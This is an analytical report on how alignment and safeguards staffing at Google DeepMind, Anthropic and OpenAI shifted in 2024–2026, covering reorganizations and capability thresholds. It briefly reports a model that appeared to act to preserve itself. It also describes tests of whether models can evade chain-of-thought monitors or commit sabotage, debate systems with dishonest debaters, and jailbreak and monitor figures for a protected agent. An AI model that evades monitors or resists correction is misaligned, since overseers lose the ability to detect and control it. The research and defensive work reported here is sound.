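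### Size and resources

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) says that the AGI team grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in the first part of 2024. At those rates, it nearly doubled in less than two years. A member of the team said that any count from 30 to 50 people was defensible in 2024, depending on who was included. If so, the team had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

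The organization at Google DeepMind grew during the same period that OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, which is good evidence that the labs did not all cut alignment research. The growth is weaker evidence about alignment's share of safety staff, because the count includes people who tested for dangerous capabilities and leaves out Gemini Safety and other teams that may have grown faster.

Shah also wrote in 2025 that none of the team's projects was short of computing power. He thought adding a given percentage of people would help about ten times as much as adding the same percentage of computing power. He was trying to recruit researchers, so he had a reason to make conditions sound good, but his account still contrasts strikingly with Superalignment's complaints.

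The team's leaders in 2024 were Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor, and Google DeepMind (2025) also names him as leader of its AGI Safety Council. Orr left to run Safeguards at Anthropic. His move does not fit the common story well, because he came from an organization that already did both alignment and safeguards work.

By 2026 Shah headed the AGI team. An undated profile, *Anca Dragan*, still lists Dragan as director of AI Safety and Alignment, but it isn't clear whether she held that post throughout 2026. The team's latest overview, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), describes large changes in the work but gives no headcount or growth rate.

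| Area | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Mainly sparse autoencoders | Probes, including for misuse, and investigations of suspicious behavior |
| Aligning current Gemini models | Mostly left to others | A new area, Deep Alignment |
| Monitoring for misalignment | A planned investment | Monitors built into AI agents that Google uses internally |
| Amplified oversight | Theory and experiments on debate | Mainly experiments on debate |
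| Frontier safety | Much of it done within the team | Spread across many Google teams |

### Interpretability researchers and misuse

In 2024 the team's interpretability researchers concentrated on sparse autoencoders. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely matches anything a person would recognize. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept, such as sarcasm or a particular city. The team designed two improved types of autoencoder and, for two small Gemma models, released a full set that outsiders can download and study.

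The researchers then tried to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Led by Neel Nanda, they now start from a problem they want to solve, look for a way that a model's internals could help, and measure progress on a simpler stand-in task.

One result was a set of probes for Gemini. Like the probes in Anthropic's classifiers, these check a model's internal signals for signs of a harmful request. Shah and Farquhar write that the interpretability researchers helped build the probes into Google's protections against misuse, which was complicated because the change affected many parts of the system that runs Gemini.

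This is the clearest case at Google DeepMind of alignment researchers taking up safeguards work, and it happened without a reorganization, since the researchers stayed on the same team. The team says it changed direction for scientific reasons, because an approach had disappointed them and they wanted to work where knowledge of a model's internals gave them an advantage. The company may also have welcomed a change that was useful for its products, but that would not invalidate the negative results.

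The researchers also used the new approach for alignment. When a model does something suspicious, they investigate whether it had a bad motive or a more innocent one. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but they found that ambiguous instructions explained its behavior. They have also built AI agents that compare two versions of a model, so safety researchers can quickly see what a new training method changed. It is not known how the team divides its time between alignment and misuse.

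### More work on current models

The AGI team used to avoid working on Gemini's current alignment problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. In 2024 a member of the team estimated that working only on safety methods for current models would slow its research about tenfold. The member added that some practical experience was worthwhile but should not be the main activity while models were "still not that capable".

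By July 2026 the team had changed its approach. Shah and Farquhar describe it as "fully in the midgame", with more emphasis on getting research into use. Its new Deep Alignment area works with the Gemini teams on methods that should also apply to later models. They give several reasons:

- Current models are probably similar to the future systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so methods that align the first may also align the second.
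- Choices made now may affect how later models behave.
- If AI progress is fast, one of the next Gemini models could itself be doing much of the research, and it would need to be aligned.

OpenAI had made a similar argument for learning from current systems, and both arguments depend on future models failing in similar ways.

Working on a commercial model is also slow. In a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah said that the process of building a model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints. A change meant to improve safety can have unexpected effects on the other constraints. A researcher who finds a better way to train Gemini to be honest may therefore spend more time checking that it still writes good code than working on honesty itself.

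The team has admitted that its earlier focus probably made it late to some useful work on current models. It has also told applicants that it has less freedom than before to tailor jobs to the people it hires, because it has taken on more ongoing duties.

Deep Alignment and most of the team's monitoring work shift the focus from future models to present ones, but both remain alignment work. The team's researchers argue that a model can hide its reasons on an easy task, because it can reach the answer without writing out any steps, but that on a hard task it needs the written steps to succeed, so reading them should reveal something about its reasons. In their tests, models struggled to evade monitors when they needed to reason in writing. The researchers and Google's security staff have since built monitors into agents used inside the company.

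### Research with no immediate use

Amplified oversight aims to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It is a good test of whether practical work has displaced long-term research. Google DeepMind's main approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth.

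The early debate experiments were discouraging. When only the debaters had the relevant information, judges who heard a debate did much worse than judges who received the information directly. When judges already had the same information as the debaters, debate did not help. Stronger debaters made judges only modestly more accurate. Shah and colleagues suspected that the problem was the models' judging rather than their arguing, and planned to train better judges.

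Another problem is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones. The opponent may know the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. The team later proposed a version in which the opponent gives a probability for each claim instead of choosing one to attack. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is wrong, which is hard because its own argument is confusing.

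In 2026 the team was still putting most of its effort on amplified oversight into debate experiments, which it had not published. It continued this long-term work after poor early results, while it largely gave up on sparse autoencoders. This makes it less likely that the team was simply abandoning research that Google couldn't use yet. However, a gradual reduction would be hard to detect without staff numbers for each area.

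### Frontier safety between the two fields

The Frontier Safety team was one half of the AGI team in 2024. It tests Google's models for dangerous capabilities and develops the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on what to do when a model reaches a capability threshold, which Google calls a critical capability level. The policy has to cover many products across Google.

Critics pointed out that the original framework contained no firm commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but replied that the science was still early and that what mattered was whether the work got done. They said their tests of Gemini 1.5 were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence.

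In 2024 the Frontier Safety team dealt mainly with misuse, so its work was closer to safeguards than to alignment. It has since taken on more safeguards and alignment work. The second version of the Frontier Safety Framework specified more clearly which protections Google should have at each level of capability, which matters most for safeguards. It also added a section on misalignment, which the team says no other company's framework had at the time. A later version added harmful manipulation.

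To assess misalignment, researchers test whether a model can act without a monitor noticing and whether it understands its own situation, such as how its developers are watching it. A model that is bad at both would find it hard to carry out a harmful plan. Because these tests measure only ability, the team uses others to assess whether a model is inclined to cause harm, including realistic situations in which a misaligned model could commit sabotage.

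An outside directory of safety research, *Google Deepmind*, lists separate teams for risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control. It describes mitigations as work such as banning accounts, training models to refuse and resisting jailbreaks, which is safeguards work. Loss of control covers alignment tests and ways to contain a misaligned model. If the directory is right, the single frontier safety subteam of 2024 has become several more specialized groups, and frontier safety includes both alignment and safeguards work.

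The work has also spread beyond the AGI team to many teams across Google, so Google could have increased its safeguards staff substantially without adding to the AGI team or taking anyone from it.

### The August 2026 leadership change

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

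Neither Nolan's report nor Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* mentions any change to the AI Safety and Alignment organization. Nolan's longer account based on interviews with staff, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), doesn't either. The team's overview came out in July, before the announcement, so it can't show whether the organization changed afterward.

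The top of the reporting line probably changed, because Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and oversees Gemini's development. The effect on safety work may be small, since Hassabis had also been responsible for both. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, so part of the change may have happened earlier.

Other engineers feared that the unit was losing its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The practical risk for the AGI team is that Kavukcuoglu could press it to work more on the next Gemini release. Because the team was already moving in that direction, outsiders would find it hard to tell his influence from its own plans.

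Nolan describes only one recent departure from Google DeepMind's safety staff. Alex Turner, who had been on the safety team for more than two years, resigned in June, before the leadership change, over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

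## Google's responsibility teams, moved into DeepMind in 2024 and out in 2026

Google moved its responsibility teams twice, while the AI Safety and Alignment organization stayed inside Google DeepMind. In April 2024 it moved the responsibility teams in Google Research, its other large research division, into DeepMind. In August 2026 news outlets reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, would join Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. No one is known to have changed from alignment to safeguards work in either move. The moves matter because Google gave nearly opposite reasons for them.

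### The move into DeepMind

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the first move in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*. He wrote that the Responsible AI teams in Research would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently put other responsibility teams in Trust and Safety, a central group where it was investing more in testing AI. Pichai expected the changes to clarify who was responsible at each stage and to improve feedback between models, products and users.

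In the same note, Google also moved Research's model-building teams to DeepMind. If the Responsible AI teams had stayed behind, they would have been in a division that no longer built large models. For staff who already worked with those model builders, the move may have preserved existing working relationships more than it strengthened them.

The announcement came soon after Google paused Gemini's image generation, which had produced inaccurate images of historical subjects, according to Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push*. Pichai did not connect this failure to the move, but access during training could help with problems of this kind.

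### The move to Global Affairs

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the second move after reading the internal email announcing it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). The Journal had also seen discussions on a message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google planned to complete the transfer in early September.

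The 90 people do at least two kinds of work. They evaluate Google's models for dangerous capabilities, testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also study how people interact with chatbots and the psychological effects of doing so. For example, a researcher might follow lonely users for several months to see whether they spend less time with friends. This research, like policy on distressed users, doesn't fit well under either alignment or safeguards.

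Tests for weapons risks can affect whether Google releases a model. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company assessed Gemini 3 against its capability thresholds in 2025 and published its reasons for considering the model safe to release. Google also gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and got assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. We don't know how much of Google's own testing the 90 people did. The Frontier Safety staff in DeepMind's AGI team also test for dangerous capabilities, so some of this testing probably stayed in the lab.

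Google told the Journal that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said that the team's work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers and its access to DeepMind and to computing power, according to iXBT's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

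The move was part of a broader effort by Google's headquarters to control DeepMind more closely. *이대로는 안 된다"⋯AI 경쟁 격화에 다급해진 구글, 딥마인드 '본사 통제' 강화* (설, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google would absorb DeepMind's non-technical support units. Google announced this at a company-wide meeting on August 6, the day after announcing that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive. Google seems to have wanted DeepMind to concentrate on Gemini. It is unclear whether Google counted the responsibility team, whose work includes testing models for weapons risks, among the non-technical support units.

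Most of what is known about the responsibility team's move comes from the Journal. Shopifreaks and Blueprint for Free Speech both credit it, while iXBT relies on Quartz for the basic facts. Their agreement on the number of staff and the objections therefore doesn't independently confirm either. But Google defended the move in a statement to the Journal and, in the part Blueprint for Free Speech quotes, did not dispute that it was happening.

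### Whether they are the same people

Google moved "Responsible AI" teams into DeepMind in 2024 and an "AI Responsibility" team out in 2026. The similar names make it easy to mistake them for the same group.

The public record doesn't establish whether the 90 people moved out of DeepMind in 2026 were the same people who had moved there in 2024. Pichai didn't name the people who moved in 2024 or say how many there were, and neither Shopifreaks nor Blueprint for Free Speech says where the 90 had worked before. DeepMind also had its own teams for safety assessments and dangerous-capability evaluations before the 2024 move.

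The 90 therefore probably include people from DeepMind's older teams, some who came from Research, and later hires. The 2026 move was not a return to an earlier arrangement for people who had always worked at DeepMind, or for former Research staff, who had come from a research division and were now joining one that deals with governments.

### Would the team be less independent?

Members of the team told managers that the move would weaken their independence. For example, they might find that a new Gemini model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus while their colleagues in Global Affairs are telling legislators that Google's own testing makes a new law unnecessary. An executive responsible for both groups would then have a reason to want the finding delayed or worded mildly.

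DeepMind's executives had a conflict of interest too, because they wanted to release Gemini. They were under particular pressure to do so in the summer of 2026. Pichai had said in May that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but it had still not appeared by mid-August, as 설 notes. A tester who reports to the head of a lab with a late model may find it hard to recommend another delay. Companies often keep auditors outside the departments they audit for this reason, and the same argument could support moving the testers out of DeepMind.

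The move thus replaces one conflict of interest with another. Pressure from the lab is most likely to affect whether a model passes its tests, while pressure from a lobbying division is more likely to affect what the public and governments hear about the results. King addressed the second problem by saying that publishing research externally would remain important and that the company would support it. Outsiders can check this promise more easily than her others by looking at what the team publishes, though they would have to allow for the time studies take and for a general decline in how much AI companies publish.

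Anthropic had made a similar change when it moved its Frontier Red Team to the Anthropic Institute. But the Institute's purpose is to inform the public, so publishing is part of its job. Google's testers have more reason than Anthropic's to worry about being able to publish, because Global Affairs represents Google's interests to governments and an embarrassing result would make that work harder.

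### Would it lose sight of Gemini's development?

The objection about access is probably the more serious one. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, the staff feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so might not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions concern that the team would be less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

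For example, developers might be planning to let Gemini remember a user's earlier conversations and bring up personal details. A researcher who hears about this over lunch can start studying emotional dependence while the feature is still an experiment. Another who finds out when the model reaches formal review may have only two weeks, and will probably run existing tests. That researcher might have permission to see the same information, but wouldn't have known to look for it.

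King's assurance applies more to permission than to this kind of informal knowledge. She also may not be able to fully guarantee either, because she does not run the Gemini teams, and their managers could later decide that outsiders need to see less.

Pichai's 2024 argument supports the staff. If being near the developers made responsibility work better then, moving away from them should make it somewhat worse now. Google could reply that it has since developed formal procedures that make physical or organizational closeness less important, or that its responsibility teams had been duplicating each other's work or missing problems that fell between them. These arguments are reasonable, but Google's statement gives no example of a problem that the 2024 arrangement caused.

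Formal procedures give testers some protection. According to Google, as of February 2026 a Launch Review forum at DeepMind had to approve each model release, and Google separately reviewed the products built on its models. After the move, however, testers would be producing evidence for a decision made in another division.

King had her own role in DeepMind's decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists her as co-chair of the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. It isn't clear whether King kept that position after the transfer. If she didn't, the team would have lost a senior advocate inside the lab, and with her some of its influence, even if it kept the same staff, computing power and access to models.

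DIGITIMES, Shopifreaks and iXBT published their accounts in the last days of August, before the transfer, so they cover promises and fears about it but not its results. Gemini 4 should provide an early test, because Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that it was already in development. Its safety documentation could show whether Google tested for as many risks as it did with Gemini 3, and whether outside evaluators again had early access. A less detailed report would be a reason for concern, but even a thorough one wouldn't show that the team had seen the model early enough to change it.

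### The refused transfers

Google turned down at least some members of the responsibility team who asked to move to research teams that would stay in DeepMind. Blueprint for Free Speech, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, reports that they asked because the move to Global Affairs alarmed them. Its wording suggests that Google refused everyone who asked, but Shopifreaks says only that Google refused some of them, so others may have succeeded. Neither says how many people asked or why Google refused.

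There are innocent explanations. The research teams may have had no vacancies, or the applicants may have lacked the right skills. Google may also have wanted to keep the team whole, because each transfer would have made it harder to maintain the staff numbers King had promised.

Even so, the refusals are good evidence that some of the objections were sincere, since people rarely try to change jobs over something that doesn't bother them. They also make King's promise about staff numbers less reassuring. A team can stay at 90 people while its most experienced members look for work elsewhere, and new hires in Global Affairs would not have the contacts among Gemini's developers that make informal access possible. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary, mentions fears that people would leave but names no one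 who had.

The reports don't identify the research teams. If any of them worked on alignment, Google was preventing people from moving towards alignment work, though the applicants may have cared more about staying near Gemini's developers than about changing fields.

### What moved and what stayed

| | April 2024 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Number not stated | About 90, with no reduction planned, according to King |
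| Remit | No change announced | No change, according to King |
| Reporting line | From Google Research to Google DeepMind | From Google DeepMind to Global Affairs |
| Computing power | Not stated | Continued access, according to King |
| Google's main reason | To be closer to the people building the models | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

The reporting line is the only one of these that definitely changed in both years. King's assurance on computing power is also less firm than it sounds, because it covers access but not a particular amount. According to 설, people at Google hoped the wider reorganization would ease disputes between projects over computing power. A team outside the lab may be in a weaker position in those disputes.

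Alignment research appears to have stayed in DeepMind. The refused requests show that research teams remained there, and Daily News reports that the teams for model behavior, privacy and security did too. Daily News is a weak source and doesn't mention alignment by name, but no account of the move lists the AGI Safety and Alignment team among those leaving.

If the promises held, Google as a whole had as many safeguards staff after the transfer as before, although DeepMind had fewer. In a count of DeepMind's employees alone, safety staff would fall by about 90 and alignment's share of them would rise. The effect could be large, since DeepMind's AGI team had 30 to 50 people in 2024. It could also distort comparisons between companies. Excluding OpenAI, Olson's rough estimate is about 173 safety staff across Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. A team of 90 equals about half that total, so including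 or excluding Google's responsibility team could change an estimate like hers more than several years of hiring would.

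## Did dangerous capabilities, incidents and law pull staff toward safeguards?

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that might have been able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and each added the protections its own policy called for. This suggests an explanation for how safeguards work could have grown at alignment's expense:

1. Models reached capability thresholds at which the labs' own policies required stronger protections.
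2. Those protections need many people.
3. The people came from alignment teams.

The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good. The third is much harder to establish, because a lab can hire new people to work on its protections instead of moving existing staff.

### The thresholds and their dates

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first written in September 2023, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic says it released all its models before May 2025 under level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

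Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stronger ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

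OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, as "High" for biological risk. It was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating, Fortune (2025) reported. The threshold was whether the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could and applied the rating as a precaution, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

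| Date | Lab and model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5's reasoning model | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |

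The two cybersecurity entries come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* and *Path to Astra*, both from 2026. OpenAI has since extended the ratings beyond its most powerful models. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

These dates show when a lab decided to act, which may not be when a model became dangerous. Labs also have a reason to delay. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because this would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

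Managers' decision to release a model under stronger protections affects staffing more than the model's true ability does, because somebody has to build those protections even if later tests show that the model didn't need them.

Preparation also began well before the announcements. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not they had proved necessary by then. OpenAI's protections for ChatGPT agent built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risks. Any staff transfers out of alignment work could therefore have happened months before the dates in the table.

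The thresholds may put less pressure on Anthropic's staffing in future. In its February 2026 policy revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not settled how dangerous they were. The company now sets itself public safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and recommends a more ambitious list of protections for the whole industry.

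### What it took to protect ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT agent shows how much work one threshold can create. The company worked with outside biosecurity experts on a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system and how. They mapped the steps an attacker would take to obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and recorded dozens of tactics. They then looked for steps that an attacker could not skip and that AI would make much easier. They expected a serious attempt to require weeks or months of persistent questioning, which gives a lab time to notice the user.

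OpenAI next sorted biological content into three main categories. The most dangerous category, which includes help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, has almost no legitimate use. The second is practical help with designing or growing an organism that can copy itself, and a vaccine researcher might also need such help. The third is general science. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests in the most dangerous category and to give no detailed, practical help with high-risk work that could also be legitimate.

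After this training, the model gave a safe answer 88% of the time on difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, so other protections had to catch the unsafe answers.

OpenAI added two monitors that check all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model categorizes the answer and determines whether the user may see it. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers.

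Staff also had safeguards work to do after release. Reviewers with expertise in biological threats helped find and ban users trying to make a weapon, and OpenAI could report extreme cases to the police. A separate team handled new jailbreaks. For each one, it might have to reproduce the attack, find out why the monitors missed it, fix the monitors and decide whether the model needed retraining.

Much of the testing involved people outside OpenAI's permanent staff. Sixteen experts in its testing network submitted 179 sets of conversations, and 16 of those sets exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI had to fix each problem or decide that its policy allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI fixed them.

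A vendor also recruited people with science backgrounds outside biology to answer questions about producing abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax. Their average score on abrin was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax it was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. This is some evidence that the protected product gave novices little help, but the study was too small to detect anything less than a large effect. It is also weak evidence of what a novice could do with the unprotected model.

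The claim that protections need many people therefore holds up, although OpenAI did not say how many worked on this one. But few of the jobs suit an alignment researcher. Virologists can design the threat model, and people who have investigated online fraud can trace banned users who return under new accounts. Alignment researchers are better suited to training the model to refuse and building the monitors, which both require machine-learning researchers. If people moved from alignment because of a threshold, they probably moved to these two jobs.

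A lab can also reuse much of its safeguard design for its next model. OpenAI described its overall approach to protecting GPT-5.5 Instant as similar to that for earlier models in the series. The work of reviewing suspicious accounts, however, grows with the number of users.

### Anthropic's target for security staff

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections combined measures against misuse with more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The misuse measures centered on Constitutional Classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. As an example of the security controls, an employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

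The security standard came with a staffing target, which is rare in published safety policies. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees to work in security or closely related areas. In May 2025 it reported that 5.2% did.

At a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% would be 52 people. If the company doubled in size, it would need at least 100 to stay within the range, 48 more than before, even if no model crossed another threshold. A fast-growing lab would normally hire most of them.

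The figure doesn't show a shift from alignment to safeguards. It covers security, which Anthropic treats as a separate field. Anthropic also gave no earlier percentage and did not say where the staff had worked before. The term "security-adjacent" is loose enough that a company close to the minimum could reach it by counting more roles as security-adjacent.

Employees outside the safety teams also contributed to the protections, so counts of safety staff would not include their work. Anthropic credits its policy with helping many departments coordinate on ASL-3.

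### Did the staff come from alignment?

A lab could expand its safeguards team after a model reached a capability threshold either by hiring or by transferring researchers from alignment. If it transferred researchers, some alignment projects should have lost named people at about that time, unless the lab replaced them quickly.

The best evidence for hiring is Dave Orr's advertisement, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, which sought machine-learning experts for the company's Safeguards team. Orr wrote that Anthropic had to do "a great job" of preventing dangerous uses because it had activated ASL-3 for Opus 4. He was recruiting at several levels of seniority, including managers. These jobs are the most likely to attract alignment researchers, but Orr was looking for people from outside the company.

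The best evidence for a transfer is Mrinank Sharma's move from sycophancy research to work on jailbreaks by April 2024. Anthropic had written its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the company says it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy's ASL-3 standard. The policy could therefore have led Sharma to work on safeguards more than a year before Opus 4 came out. But he may simply have found jailbreaks interesting, and this is only one case.

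Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also started working on misuse, but they gave a scientific reason for the change and didn't attribute it to a threshold.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness around the time of its first High rating in cybersecurity. VKTR describes him as a former AI safety researcher. If he had been doing alignment research at Anthropic, the field lost an alignment researcher to dangerous-capability work. Capability thresholds could reduce alignment work across the industry through hires like this, which a search for transfers within each company would miss.

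One documented trade-off was entirely within security. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 so that it could use the same resources to improve its everyday defenses, which it said would do more for safety. A lab that urgently needs people can therefore move them from longer-term work in the same field without taking anyone from alignment.

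Anthropic's alignment blog grew in 2025, the year of the ASL-3 decision, so a large transfer of staff to safeguards seems unlikely, though a few people may have moved.

### Comparing the dates

| Reorganization | Date | Relation to the thresholds | Could a threshold explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI disbands Superalignment | May 2024 | A year before the first decision | No |
| OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Seven months before the first decision | Very unlikely |
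| Anthropic announces its Safeguards Research Team | February 2025 | Three months before ASL-3 | Yes, as preparation |
| OpenAI merges Model Behavior into Post Training | August 2025 | Weeks after the rating of ChatGPT agent | Unlikely, since the team worked on personality |
| Anthropic temporarily reassigns engineers | April 2026 | Eleven months after ASL-3 | Partly, since Anthropic cited the abilities of Claude Mythos |
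| OpenAI puts its safety teams under its head of alignment | July 2026 | Five months after the first High rating in cybersecurity | Possibly, though OpenAI cited faster releases |

The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, the best-known case, came too early to be explained by dangerous capabilities, incidents or law. Jan Leike blamed the company's focus on products. OpenAI's preparations for biological risks date back to about the same time, so managers could already have been moving resources in anticipation, but no public account names a member of Leike's team who left to work on those risks.

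The timing fits Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team best. Anthropic announced the team while preparing to use stronger protections, but the team was mostly an existing group with a new name.

Anthropic's reassignment in April 2026 is the clearest case of a lab moving staff because of a model's abilities, but the company did not say that any of them came from alignment work.

The incidents of 2026 explain the shift toward safeguards less well. Anthropic's reassignment and OpenAI's merger both began before the labs learned of the incidents, and the incidents also created alignment work.

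### Distressed and underage users

Harm to ordinary users could also have increased demand for safeguards staff. The capability thresholds don't cover this harm, since a model can give harmful advice to a distressed teenager even if it can't help anyone build a weapon.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*), alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. More families sued that November. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and its safety news page lists further protections for teenagers in October 2026. The timing makes a connection between the first lawsuit and the September controls plausible, but product changes don't show how many people the company hired or moved.

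OpenAI was already working on the problem when the Raines sued. Its report on ChatGPT agent, published the month before, included results from a new set of long test conversations, some involving self-harm. When users said they intended to harm themselves, the agent avoided unsafe answers in 91% of cases, compared with 87% for an earlier model, o3. OpenAI also listed reduced sycophancy among the improvements in GPT-5, released earlier in August. The lawsuits may have led OpenAI to put more people on this work.

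Cases like these create both alignment and safeguards work. Teaching a model to stop agreeing with a user's despair is alignment work if the developer wants the model to protect that user. Estimating a user's age, giving parents controls and sending worrying conversations to a human reviewer are safeguards. Lawsuits might push a lab to do more of both, so user harm is a poor explanation for a shift in only one direction.

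Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI's research on distressed users to Anthropic's alignment team shows how the same expertise can lead towards alignment.

Both labs have also advertised jobs in this area, which is evidence that they were willing to hire outsiders, but the advertisements don't mention the lawsuits.

### Legal duties

The law came too late to explain the first threshold decisions. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after the ASL-3 decision and the rating of ChatGPT agent. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The labs could have hired in anticipation of these laws, but Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped to shape them.

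The three sets of rules require frontier developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it meets these requirements through public documents such as its Frontier Compliance Framework. Lawyers, policy staff and testers can do most of this writing, so the rules give a lab little reason to move alignment researchers. The rules may affect safeguards later, because a company that has published a plan will find it harder to cut the staff who carry it out.

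The labs gave reasons other than legal duties for their largest changes in 2026, such as faster releases at OpenAI and exposure to attack at Anthropic. These short public statements are weak evidence that the law had no effect, since a company may consider compliance too routine to mention. The closest link to a regulator is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the company is required to keep under its agreements with California and Delaware. But OpenAI had set up the committee in 2024, and the requirement didn't move any safety staff.

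### What would confirm the explanation

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a dated list of alignment researchers who moved to safeguards in the months before May or July 2025, with a memo that gave the coming threshold as the reason. Such records would be the strongest confirmation that the threshold drew staff to safeguards.

Job advertisements could provide indirect evidence of whether companies staffed safeguards work by hiring or by transferring alignment researchers. If Epoch AI's archive of openings goes back far enough, researchers could count advertisements for machine-learning jobs in safeguards before and after each threshold and compare them with the names on later safeguards papers. Many new names after a burst of advertisements would suggest hiring, while few advertisements followed by names from the same company's recent alignment papers would suggest transfers.

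Labs could settle this question more easily by publishing yearly percentages for alignment and safeguards, like the 5.2% Anthropic has published for security. These would show whether alignment's share fell after a model reached a capability threshold. To show whether safeguards grew by taking staff from alignment, labs would also have to report how many of the new safeguards staff had transferred from there.

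## Did commercial pressure, leadership conflict or integration weaken alignment teams?

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment a year before any lab strengthened its protections in case a model had reached a dangerous capability threshold, so those measures cannot explain the end of that team and may not explain the end of others. Current and former lab employees and outside critics have offered five explanations.

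| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Case that fits worst |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure took resources from work with no near-term use | Long-term research shrinks while safety work that helps sell products grows, especially before a stock market listing | Google DeepMind's growing AGI safety team |
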